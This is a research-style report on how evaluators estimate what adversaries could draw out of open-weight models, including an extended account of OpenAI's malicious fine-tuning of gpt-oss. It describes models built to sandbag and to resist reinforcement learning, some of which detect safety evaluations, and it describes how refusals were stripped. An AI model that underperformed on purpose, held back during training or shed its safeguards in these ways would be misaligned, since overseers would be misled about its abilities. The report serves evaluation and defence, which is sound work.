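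Taylor and colleagues ran a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team had to identify those two. Both, called Cedar and Oak, came from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on a set of hacking challenges. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the models on one correct demonstration. This always raised Cedar's score above the one it got with the password that unlocked its hidden abilities. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges, compared with 13 from the password, so the training must have improved something besides the ability the researchers had hidden.

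Training on other tasks worked for Cedar but did almost nothing for Oak. This matters for dangerous fields, where evaluators may prefer to train on a related but harmless subject and hope the effect carries over. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen strong transfer between subjects, but the Oak result shows that an evaluator who relies on it can miss an ability that a model withholds in only one field.

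In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to resist reinforcement learning by avoiding successful attempts on certain tasks, which left little to reward. On programming tasks, the original model passed about 65 per cent of the test cases, while the altered one passed about 20 per cent when it detected signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of weakly altered models but not those of strongly altered ones. In a biology test with a search tool, one model used the tool more often as training went on but became less accurate.

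Supervised fine-tuning recovered the same abilities quickly. The biology model needed ten training steps, with 2,560 examples available, and the strongly altered programming model took about 100 steps on good answers from a smaller model. If an evaluator has any usable demonstrations, it makes sense to try fine-tuning on them before concluding from a failed reinforcement-learning run that an ability is absent. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that complete demonstrations may not exist for the abilities that matter most. They built the resistance into their models deliberately, but they found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about that training.

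Le and colleagues found new evidence that activation steering can recover hidden abilities. Earlier attempts had pushed a model's activity in a direction, whereas Le and colleagues set it to the level it has when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, matching fine-tuning on every one without changing the weights. It also worked on two models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but it recovered only 44 per cent on a third and failed against circuit-breaking. The method needs a few examples of the model's internal activity while it answers honestly. Le and colleagues could get these with the password, but an evaluator without it would have to find another way to make the model answer honestly.

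Fine-tuning isn't always the best method either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that it worked much less well on two password-locked versions of Mistral, another open-weight model. On one of them, low-rank fine-tuning averaged 39 per cent accuracy over five trials, plus or minus 12 points, and full fine-tuning averaged 28 per cent, plus or minus 17. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, with no training, reached 58 per cent. With results this variable, a single run could badly mislead an evaluator, so evaluators should repeat a training run before calling it a failure. They should also always try simple prompting.

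In these experiments the researchers knew the ability was already there. With an ordinary model, a higher score after fine-tuning might reflect a hidden ability or a newly learned one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much predictive information the training put into the weights. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records its log loss on the correct answer, in bits. The excess description length is the sum of these losses minus the finished model's total loss on the same examples.

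Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. A model that guesses at random needs 2 bits to encode each answer, and a well-trained one might need 0.1. If the model improves to 0.1 after just ten examples, the total for all 1,000 questions is 119 bits. The fully trained model would need 100, so the excess is only 19 bits, which suggests that training mostly uncovered an ability the model already had. If the model improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, the total is about 1,050 bits and the excess about 950, which looks more like learning. Both models end with the same ability, so they pose the same risk from anyone who can afford the training, but the first needs far less data.

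### Checking a run for failure or contamination

If training in biology also makes the model worse at reasoning, the biology score may understate what someone who trained it more carefully could achieve. Evaluators should run several unrelated tests before and after training, because a single test can miss the damage. In Jang and colleagues' programming experiment, training a model to underperform left its general knowledge unchanged but reduced its score in mathematics. Taylor and colleagues allowed their honest models to lose no more than five percentage points on any of the contest's tasks, which is a reasonable limit for evaluators too. If a score drops further, they should go back to an earlier copy of the model or repeat the run with gentler training.

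Scores can also rise for the wrong reason, most obviously when test questions leak into the training data. This is a particular risk in further pretraining on internet text, because many test questions are published online. Evaluators should search the training data for the questions and close paraphrases, and keep some new, unpublished questions for the final test. If the model does much better on the old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, it has probably memorised some of the old ones.

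A search for copied questions would not find every leak. Taylor and colleagues trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most of the models then won nearly every game. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from that game. Changing the opponent's moves would have shown whether the models had learned to play.

Evaluators can also inflate a result by using the test itself to choose the best version of the model. If a model's true score is 50 per cent, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Testing ten equally good versions and reporting the best score would add about 8 points on average if their errors were independent. Taylor and colleagues chose the training stage with the largest gain on the test, which was defensible for spotting suspicious models but would overstate a model's ability. Evaluators can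 avoid this problem by choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

If the score is still rising when training stops, the result underestimates what the adapter could reach with more training. Evaluators should save copies of the adapter throughout the run and test each one. If the last few scores are still rising, evaluators should continue training or report the result as unfinished, and perhaps estimate where the curve would have gone. But a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. The scores of Jang and colleagues' strongly altered programming models stayed flat throughout reinforcement learning, even though the models kept an ability that supervised fine-tuning could recover.

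The model may still refuse some questions after training meant to remove refusals. Suppose it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 40 per cent if refusals count as failures and 50 per cent if they are left out, but the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. If it could have answered all 20 correctly, its true score would be 60 per cent. Evaluators should report refusals separately, then retry those questions or train the model further until few refusals remain.

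Some failures are harder to classify. During Taylor and colleagues' contest, Oak repeatedly misused its tools on the hacking challenges. It was hiding its ability, but a smaller, honest model made similar mistakes, so the investigators couldn't tell from the transcripts whether Oak was failing on purpose. METR's *autonomy evals guide* also warns that evaluators may overestimate a model if they dismiss failures that reflect real limits as spurious. Fixing the suspected fault, for example by repairing the tool, and running the same tasks again is a better check than judging from the transcript.

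Evaluators can test the whole procedure on a model with a known ability. They could password-lock a copy of a similar model and have colleagues who don't know the password try to recover the ability with the planned methods and budget. If they fail, the procedure can't support a claim that the new model lacks an ability. Success is weaker evidence, since Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for other reasons.

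## A full example: OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The same day, Wallace and colleagues published the results of their malicious fine-tuning, in which they trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Wallace said the new tests were meant to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do.

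Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without it. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the adapted model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

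The framework also covers AI self-improvement. A model is rated High in this category if it would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with and without its refusals, and both versions fell clearly short of High. They did no specialised training for this category because the model had already practised many software and research tasks and they thought more practice would add little, though they did not test that assumption.

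### The assumed adapter and the starting model

Wallace and colleagues assumed that whoever adapted the model could spend seven figures on chips, but they don't report how much computing their own runs used, so readers can't tell how much of that budget the runs would have taken.

The researchers began training from a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, which they describe as similar in ability to the finished model. OpenAI had already filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining text and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, with gpt-oss on its highest reasoning setting. Because the model had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, they expected it to improve at particular skills but not to change dramatically in general ability.

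To judge whether the adapted gpt-oss reached High, OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model it had placed below that level. It had treated its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the threshold there lay somewhere between the two closed models. If the adapted gpt-oss did no better than o3, it should also be below High, provided that the tests measure the skills that matter. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 with its refusals removed, to represent what someone might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. For cyber, it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time.

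### Removing refusals and training in biology

OpenAI first ran an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. The model then refused almost none of them and kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

The researchers then trained it in biology. They taught it to use a web browser while it reasoned, and trained it on public question sets, OpenAI's internal specialist data and exercises in debugging laboratory procedures. They built those exercises because debugging was the skill furthest below the experts' level in early experiments.

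Four tests stood in for the ability to help with a biological weapon:

- Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of things that people usually learn at the bench or from colleagues.
- In Gryphon Free Response, the model writes long answers to sensitive questions about biological threats, and another model marks them against a rubric.
- In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure.
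- TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, is similar but uses procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that do not appear online.

The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues plotted, with the expert baselines. The three rival open-weight models had no browser.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
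|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
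| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The expert baselines were calculated in different ways. The 80 per cent is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 36.4 per cent is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates. Wallace and colleagues also describe ProtocolQA's 54 per cent as an 80th-percentile score, but OpenAI calls it the experts' consensus score in the model card and gives a median of 42 per cent. The adapted model scores well below both figures.

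Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding browsing. On Gryphon Free Response, the original model refused everything, and removing refusals alone accounted for 62.5 of the final 71.5 points. On Tacit Knowledge, browsing added 8.4 points and the biology training only 0.3. Across the four tests, the biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points to the scores of a model that already had its refusals removed and could browse.

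ProtocolQA is the most informative result, because the team had aimed training data directly at it. The score fell by 4 points when they removed refusals, then recovered and finished only 1.7 points above the original. The early fall might be noise, or the training that removed refusals may have done some harm that didn't show up on GPQA. Refusals don't explain the fall, since OpenAI checked that the model never refused on this test.

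Wallace and colleagues calculated 95 per cent intervals by bootstrapping, or resampling the results many times to see how much the average moves. Some of the intervals are several points wide, so a difference of 1 or 2 points means little. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and a score of 28 per cent on a single pass would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Repeated attempts reduce that margin, and so does comparing two models on the same questions. On TroubleshootingBench, the adapted model's lead over DeepSeek R1 is equivalent to about four of the 52 questions, and the researchers found it statistically significant.

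The adapted model trailed o3 most clearly in debugging, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 points on TroubleshootingBench. The two models were roughly level on the other two tests. In the paper's text, the adapted model leads by one point on Tacit Knowledge, but in the plotted scores it trails by about one point. Neither difference would affect the conclusion.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped to run four more tests, which covered work with dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average the adapted model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. For the DeepSeek comparison, the researchers used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on R1, rather than adapting or equipping DeepSeek themselves. OpenAI's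 card is slightly less favourable to gpt-oss, reporting that SecureBio found it less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep.

Models have since scored much higher on these tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a later OpenAI model's score on the virology test as about 54 per cent. Human experts had averaged 22 per cent, although the versions of the test may differ. In 2025, when o3 was near the frontier, a result close to o3's was more reassuring than a result close to its contemporaries' would be for a new model.

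Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer each Tacit Knowledge question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't help. To see whether halving the biology data had held gpt-oss back, they compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved. They removed o4-mini's refusals too. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The researchers infer that someone adapting the model might not gain much quickly from further pretraining on biology. But the comparison concerns the quantity of biology text, so it is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

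### The cyber run

The cyber training used capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI sorts these challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. It trained the model on 264 challenges from the high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets and kept the professional set for the final test. It used Cybench, a public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training, after removing any challenges that overlapped with its own. It therefore didn't choose the best version by its score on the final test.

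The model worked in a command-line environment with standard security tools and a web browser. Because people post solutions to public challenges online, the researchers had o3 list sites that hosted them, then blocked those sites. They also blocked pages that contained the hidden text or, in most cases, the name of the challenge. They saw no cheating through the browser.

OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at every challenge and reported pass@12. Training slightly raised the score on the professional challenges, but the new score was still within the original model's interval and 3 percentage points below o3's. The paper labels the intervals as 95 per cent, but a footnote describes them as running from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would make them 90 per cent intervals. OpenAI calculated them by resampling attempts at a fixed set of challenges, so they leave out the uncertainty from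 the choice of challenges.

The harder test used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps. OpenAI rated four easy and one medium. Every model scored 0 per cent without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but OpenAI reports in the card that no model solved any scenario even then. There was no human baseline, but the researchers expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the CTF challenges.

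Those zeros don't rule out some ability. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each evaluation. If that means 30 per range, a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each trial would still fail all 30 about 4 per cent of the time, yet it would have a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. A 10 per cent success rate on all five ranges is very unlikely, since even an average of 2 per cent would produce 150 straight failures only about one time in 20. But the test could have missed occasional success on one range, and it gave no credit for completing most of an attack.

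Refusal removal and browsing, which had helped most in biology, made almost no difference on the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The adapted model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing produced information that helped it in only 4 per cent.

Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses in how it carried out tasks and had little to do with security knowledge. It misjudged how long its tools would run, wasted time on slow commands, sent badly formatted instructions, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred more security exercises did not fix these faults.

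OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3. In a second version, gpt-oss first rewrote the solutions in its own words, in case the other model's style was making them hard to learn from. Neither version helped. Letting the model draft several possible next actions and pick the best produced only a small gain. No extra method raised the score by more than 4 percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. Making more separate attempts could help, but OpenAI estimated that it would take hundreds.

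In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered abilities that reinforcement learning had failed to reach. Both methods failed on gpt-oss, so it is less likely that the model had strong hacking skills that the training failed to bring out. A larger or better set of exercises might still have taught it new skills.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

Wallace and colleagues thought their scaffolds, as well as the small training sets, might have held the model back. The scaffolds gave it little more than a browser or a terminal. Other researchers have got better hacking results from scaffolds that keep track of progress and hand parts of the job to separate agents. Specialist software or a combination of several models might also have helped. Many of the cyber failures involved lost time and abandoned plans, so a scaffold that managed the work for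 the model seems the most obvious thing to try next.

The team did no further pretraining, which is the most serious omission in the biology run. They point out that many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge about the world rather than on reasoning, and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might add more than reinforcement learning could. OpenAI had those documents and could have tested the effect directly, whereas an outsider would have to find equivalents.

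All of these limits could make gpt-oss look less capable than it might become. The comparison with rival models probably errs in the opposite direction, because Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking in the same way. They used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past those models' refusals, but gave them neither the biology training nor the same tools. The study therefore underestimates what people could already make from those models and probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which is the safer error when deciding on a release.

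The tests are another source of doubt. Most of the biology questions are harmless stand-ins for particular steps that might stop a novice, and the models rank differently from one test to another. The researchers also note that the scores don't measure some differences that could matter to someone misusing a model, such as how easy it is to run or fine-tune and how often it makes things up.

### METR's review

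OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before release. In October, METR (2025) published an account of its part. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says this didn't alter its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted recommendations about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding evaluations if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and its staff could carry them out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. That ruled out slow work, such as lengthy further pretraining or collecting a large new set of expert data. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also hadn't asked METR to consider model adaptation by someone with more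 resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the weights.

OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft with preliminary results from a different model, o4-mini, along with a description of the training data and transcripts of o4-mini's tests. It also held a one-hour question session with them. It then ran the gpt-oss experiments, taking their advice into account. METR could therefore improve the experiment, but its recommendations aren't an independent check of the gpt-oss results.

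METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA. It was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a gpt-oss model that did well on it might have counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. The debugging exercises in the biology training also addressed one of METR's requests. In its other urgent recommendations, METR asked for plots of how scores grew with more computation per answer, clearer assumptions about adapters with few resources, refusal rates before and after training, and clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

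OpenAI only partly met the last request. It explained why it had kept ProtocolQA in the assessment, but published no rule for which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't reveal them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the adapted gpt-oss generally scored no better than o3, but not that o3 belonged below the thresholds. A developer that keeps its thresholds private could also change them after seeing the results, without outsiders knowing. METR asked OpenAI to open its thresholds to outside scrutiny in future.

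METR and OpenAI give different counts of how many of METR's recommendations OpenAI adopted. In its summary table, METR counts eight of 17, including five of the six urgent ones. The eight are made up of five of the seven recommendations on elicitation, two of the six on extra evaluations and one of the three on other information. METR does not count the only recommendation on mitigations as adopted. In its text, METR writes that OpenAI's model card reports nine of the 17 as adopted.

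The figure of nine in OpenAI's card is the number of high-urgency recommendations that OpenAI acted on, out of 12 that reviewers had labelled that way. In total, the card reports 22 recommendations from all the reviewers together, of which OpenAI acted on 11. It gives no separate total for METR, which counts 17 recommendations of its own, six of them urgent. Subtracting METR's figures from the card's would leave the other reviewers with five recommendations, six of them urgent, which is impossible. OpenAI must have grouped or labelled some items differently. For METR's own recommendations, eight of 17 is the better figure, because METR breaks it down by category.

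OpenAI explained why it rejected three urgent recommendations. It declined to use the strongest scaffolding on every test because partial trials suggested little to gain. It kept ProtocolQA among its criteria, despite a recommendation to drop it as an imperfect measure of real laboratory troubleshooting. It also declined to measure how well an adapter could do by combining models, for example by putting most questions to a stronger closed model and using gpt-oss only for the ones that model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the calculation would reveal little. That is a fair reason for skipping the calculation on those tests, but it leaves open whether gpt-oss could answer the questions a closed model refused in a real attempt, where refusals would be more common.

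### What the study established for its budget

Removing gpt-oss's refusals was enough to raise its score on Gryphon Free Response from zero to more than three times the expert baseline. This result is solid, and the score without refusals is the right starting point for assessing the model's knowledge of biological threats.

The study shows that biology training by a skilled team with OpenAI's software and a modest amount of data could add only a few points, and that the resulting model was still well behind both o3 and the experts in debugging laboratory work. Few outsiders in 2025 could have made better use of the same data. The experiment gives little indication of what a group with much better data could do, particularly one that could replace the filtered documents. The cyber result is convincing for this kind of training, with a few hundred exercises and simple tools. It is less convincing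 for someone who builds a good scaffold, because poor management of the work caused so many of the failures.

The results are harder to interpret for an adapter with millions of dollars to spend, because the team's own spending is unknown. If the team spent $100,000 on chips, the study did not test a $5 million effort, even if a lack of useful data would have kept the extra money from helping much. In its card, OpenAI describes the cyber scores as probable lower bounds on capability, since better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. This description is more accurate than Wallace's "upper bound".

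Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because OpenAI kept the adapted weights private and published only a general account of the training, to avoid helping anyone misuse the model. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the public has to rely on OpenAI's own measurements, except for SecureBio's part in the biology tests.

In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they concluded instead that the "net new harm" from the release was limited. In biology, the evidence for this is that rival open-weight models scored similarly on most tests. This evidence would hold even if OpenAI had set the threshold for High in the wrong place, but it depends on how well those tests represent the danger.

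### Later adaptations

*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) tested refusal removal on models including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model. Its scores measure how safely models respond to harmful requests. They help show how easily safeguards can be removed, but they can't confirm or overturn OpenAI's findings about biology and hacking skill.

Work on other models gives more reason to question the flat cyber result. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), researchers trained open-weight models, including Qwen, for hacking and found CTF ability "highly sensitive to the post-training recipe". Success rates differed between versions that shared a starting model or a family of training methods. Their models still trailed the best closed ones on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing flaws in real open-source software. GPT-5.5 Cyber scored 85.6 per cent and Claude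 Mythos Preview 83.1 per cent.

OpenAI tried reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on one small collection of challenges, so it tested only a few possible training recipes. The newer models may also have started with better general skills than gpt-oss, whose trouble using tools and managing time would have limited the gains from almost any security training. Applying the newer recipes to gpt-oss-120b and testing it on the same professional challenges would show how much of OpenAI's flat result came from the model and how much from the training.

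## Estimating results beyond the tested budget

An evaluator who has spent $24,000 on chips may need to know what someone could do with $240,000. The usual method is to score the model at several affordable budgets, choose a formula whose curve resembles the results, fit it to them, and use it to calculate the score at the larger budget. To check the formula, the evaluator can fit it without the largest run and see how well it predicts that run's score.

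A single reinforcement learning run can supply many points on a curve of score against compute, because each copy of the model saved during the run can be tested. Measuring the effect of more data takes a separate run for each dataset size. All the runs need the same training method, scaffold and questions.

### Early formulas for fine-tuning data

The first formulas concerned data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models on English text and then fine-tuned them on Python code. They worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well if it had never seen the English. Their formula is

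T = k × Fᵅ × Nᵝ

T is that extra Python, in characters, F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results. For English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on English was worth roughly 1,000 times as much Python as the fine-tuning data. The formula gives about 470 times, so even a good fit across several orders of magnitude can be off by a factor of two in a single case. With α at 0.18, ten times as much fine-tuning data makes T only 1.5 times larger, so pretraining helps most when specialist data is scarce, as it usually is in dangerous fields.

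The formula holds only when data is scarce. When data was plentiful, small models trained first on English did worse than models trained on Python alone. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python as a target, and they did not know whether the pattern would extend to supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, combined the size of the model and the amount of fine-tuning data in one formula:

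L = A ÷ (Xᵅ × Dᵝ) + E

L is the model's error in predicting the test text, D is the amount of fine-tuning data, and X is the number of parameters or another quantity, such as the amount of pretraining data. E is the error that would remain however large X and D became, and A, α and β are again fitted constants.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on translation and summarisation, and kept a 16-billion-parameter model to check it. Most errors were small, but some forecasts for the largest model were far off, particularly for low-rank fine-tuning on English-to-Chinese translation. They blame the small number of model sizes and the unstable pretraining of the largest model.

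The constants also varied widely between tasks and methods. Full fine-tuning usually gained much more from extra data than low-rank fine-tuning did. An evaluator who can afford only low-rank runs might therefore fit a curve that matches their results closely and still underestimate what a professional team could achieve by training every weight on a larger dataset.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a term for the mismatch between two kinds of text:

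L = (A × p⁻ᵅ + G) × f⁻ᵝ + E

Here p is the number of pretraining tokens, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and G is the "transfer gap", the part of the problem that more pretraining on the original text cannot remove. If G is large, only specialist data will help much. The formula is based on a single model size, 2.8 billion parameters, and a formula with a different form might well predict the results better.

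All three formulas forecast how well a model predicts text. A release decision depends more on the share of tasks the model can complete, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Later work on reinforcement learning therefore used curves that level off.

### S-shaped curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to find out whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. They fitted this curve:

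R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R is the average share of attempts that succeed after the run has used C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. M is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

In their longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 chip-hours. They tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. Fitting the S-shaped curve to scores from between 1,500 and 50,000 chip-hours gave an estimated ceiling of 64.5 per cent, and the run levelled off near 65 per cent.

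A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, did much worse on the same scores. It has the form R = A − D ÷ Cᴮ, where D is another fitted constant. Its fitted ceiling was 100 per cent, but this dropped to 74 per cent when Khatri and colleagues excluded scores from the first 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve's ceiling stayed at 64.5 per cent.

This success is less impressive than the doubling of compute suggests. With the published constants (M of about 10,900 hours and B of 1.7), the model had already made 93 per cent of its possible gain by 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run added only about another 5 per cent. Khatri and colleagues also fitted their standard recipe up to 8,000 hours and checked it at 16,000, and fitted a larger model up to 16,000 hours and checked it at 45,000. Both had made about 90 per cent of their gain when the forecast began. An evaluator who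 had stopped the longest run at 10,000 hours would have seen less than half of the possible gain, and forecasting from there is much harder.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent for one recipe. Letting the model write longer answers raised it from 61 to 64.5 per cent for another, although progress was slower at first. Three repeat runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 points, so these differences are probably real. An evaluator who chooses a method based on short runs may pick one with a lower ceiling.

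Some recipes never reach the ceiling on their fitted curve. A version of DeepSeek's training method became unstable after about 6,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues traced many such failures to answers that hit the length limit before the model had finished. When this happened to 10 to 15 per cent of answers, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. Evaluators should track the share of answers cut off this way, because a run that fails for this reason can look like one that has reached the model's limit.

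The formula also assumes a fixed set of training problems. In these experiments, more compute meant more passes through a collection of about 53,000 problems. A curve fitted to OpenAI's hacking runs would therefore forecast only the effect of more training on the same challenges. The forecasts applied to test problems of the same kind as the training problems. In runs that used fewer problems per training step, scores on those test problems kept rising while scores on outside tests stalled.

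### Two curves through the same scores

An invented example shows how much the choice of formula can matter. A model scores 20 per cent before training. An evaluator trains it for 8,000 H100-hours, and copies saved along the way score 30, 37, 43 and 50 per cent.

The scores rise by about the same amount each time the compute doubles, so the evaluator tries a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

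score = 30.1 + 6.6 × log₂(C ÷ 1,000)

The evaluator also tries the S-shaped curve, with R₀ at 20, A at 60, M at 2,800 hours and B at 1.

| H100-hours | Invented score | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| 2,000 | 37 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 4,000 | 43 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| 8,000 | 50 | 49.9 | 49.6 |
| 80,000 | not tested | 71.8 | 58.6 |

Both formulas fit every score to within about half a point, but their predictions for ten times the tested budget differ by 13 points. If the capability threshold were 65 per cent, the S-shaped curve would never cross it, while the line would cross it at about 39,000 hours, which cost $115,000 at late-November prices.

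Choosing an S-shaped curve on principle would still leave the estimate uncertain. Another S-shaped curve, with a ceiling of 80, M at 7,500 hours and B at 0.7, comes within two points of every score and gives 70 per cent at 80,000 hours. A test of 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to distinguish the two S-shaped curves. The ceiling becomes clear only after the scores have visibly started to level off.

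More compute would help the evaluator choose between the line and the first S-shaped curve. They differ by only 2.5 points at 16,000 hours, but at 32,000 hours they give 63 and 57 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, so that gap would be fairly clear. Testing at 32,000 hours would cost about $94,000, compared with $236,000 for the full 80,000 hours. An evaluator who can't afford the 32,000-hour run should report the whole range, from 59 to 72 per cent, and treat the threshold as one the model could reach.

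### Gains measured in pretraining

A rise of 10 points may be trivial on one test and remarkable on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and an adapter then improves it. If the developer would have needed compute C′ to reach the same score by pretraining alone, then

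compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

In one example, researchers trained a second model to judge answers to mathematics problems. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 answers to each problem and submitted the one the judge rated highest. It beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute. Training the judge took about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute, but each final answer then took 200 times as much compute to produce as before.

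| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of original compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Training to use a web browser | more than 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained judge | more than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, by prompting | more than 9 | none | 10 times |
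| A scaffold that searches over possible programs | more than 10 | none | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically took less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Someone adapting a model on a budget far smaller than that of the original run can therefore still make a large difference on a particular kind of task. Each gain figure applies only to the tests used to measure it, since learning to use a calculator, for example, does little for a model's prose.

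The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from other researchers' papers, which often compared models from different families. Many figures are minimums, because the improved model beat the largest model available for comparison.

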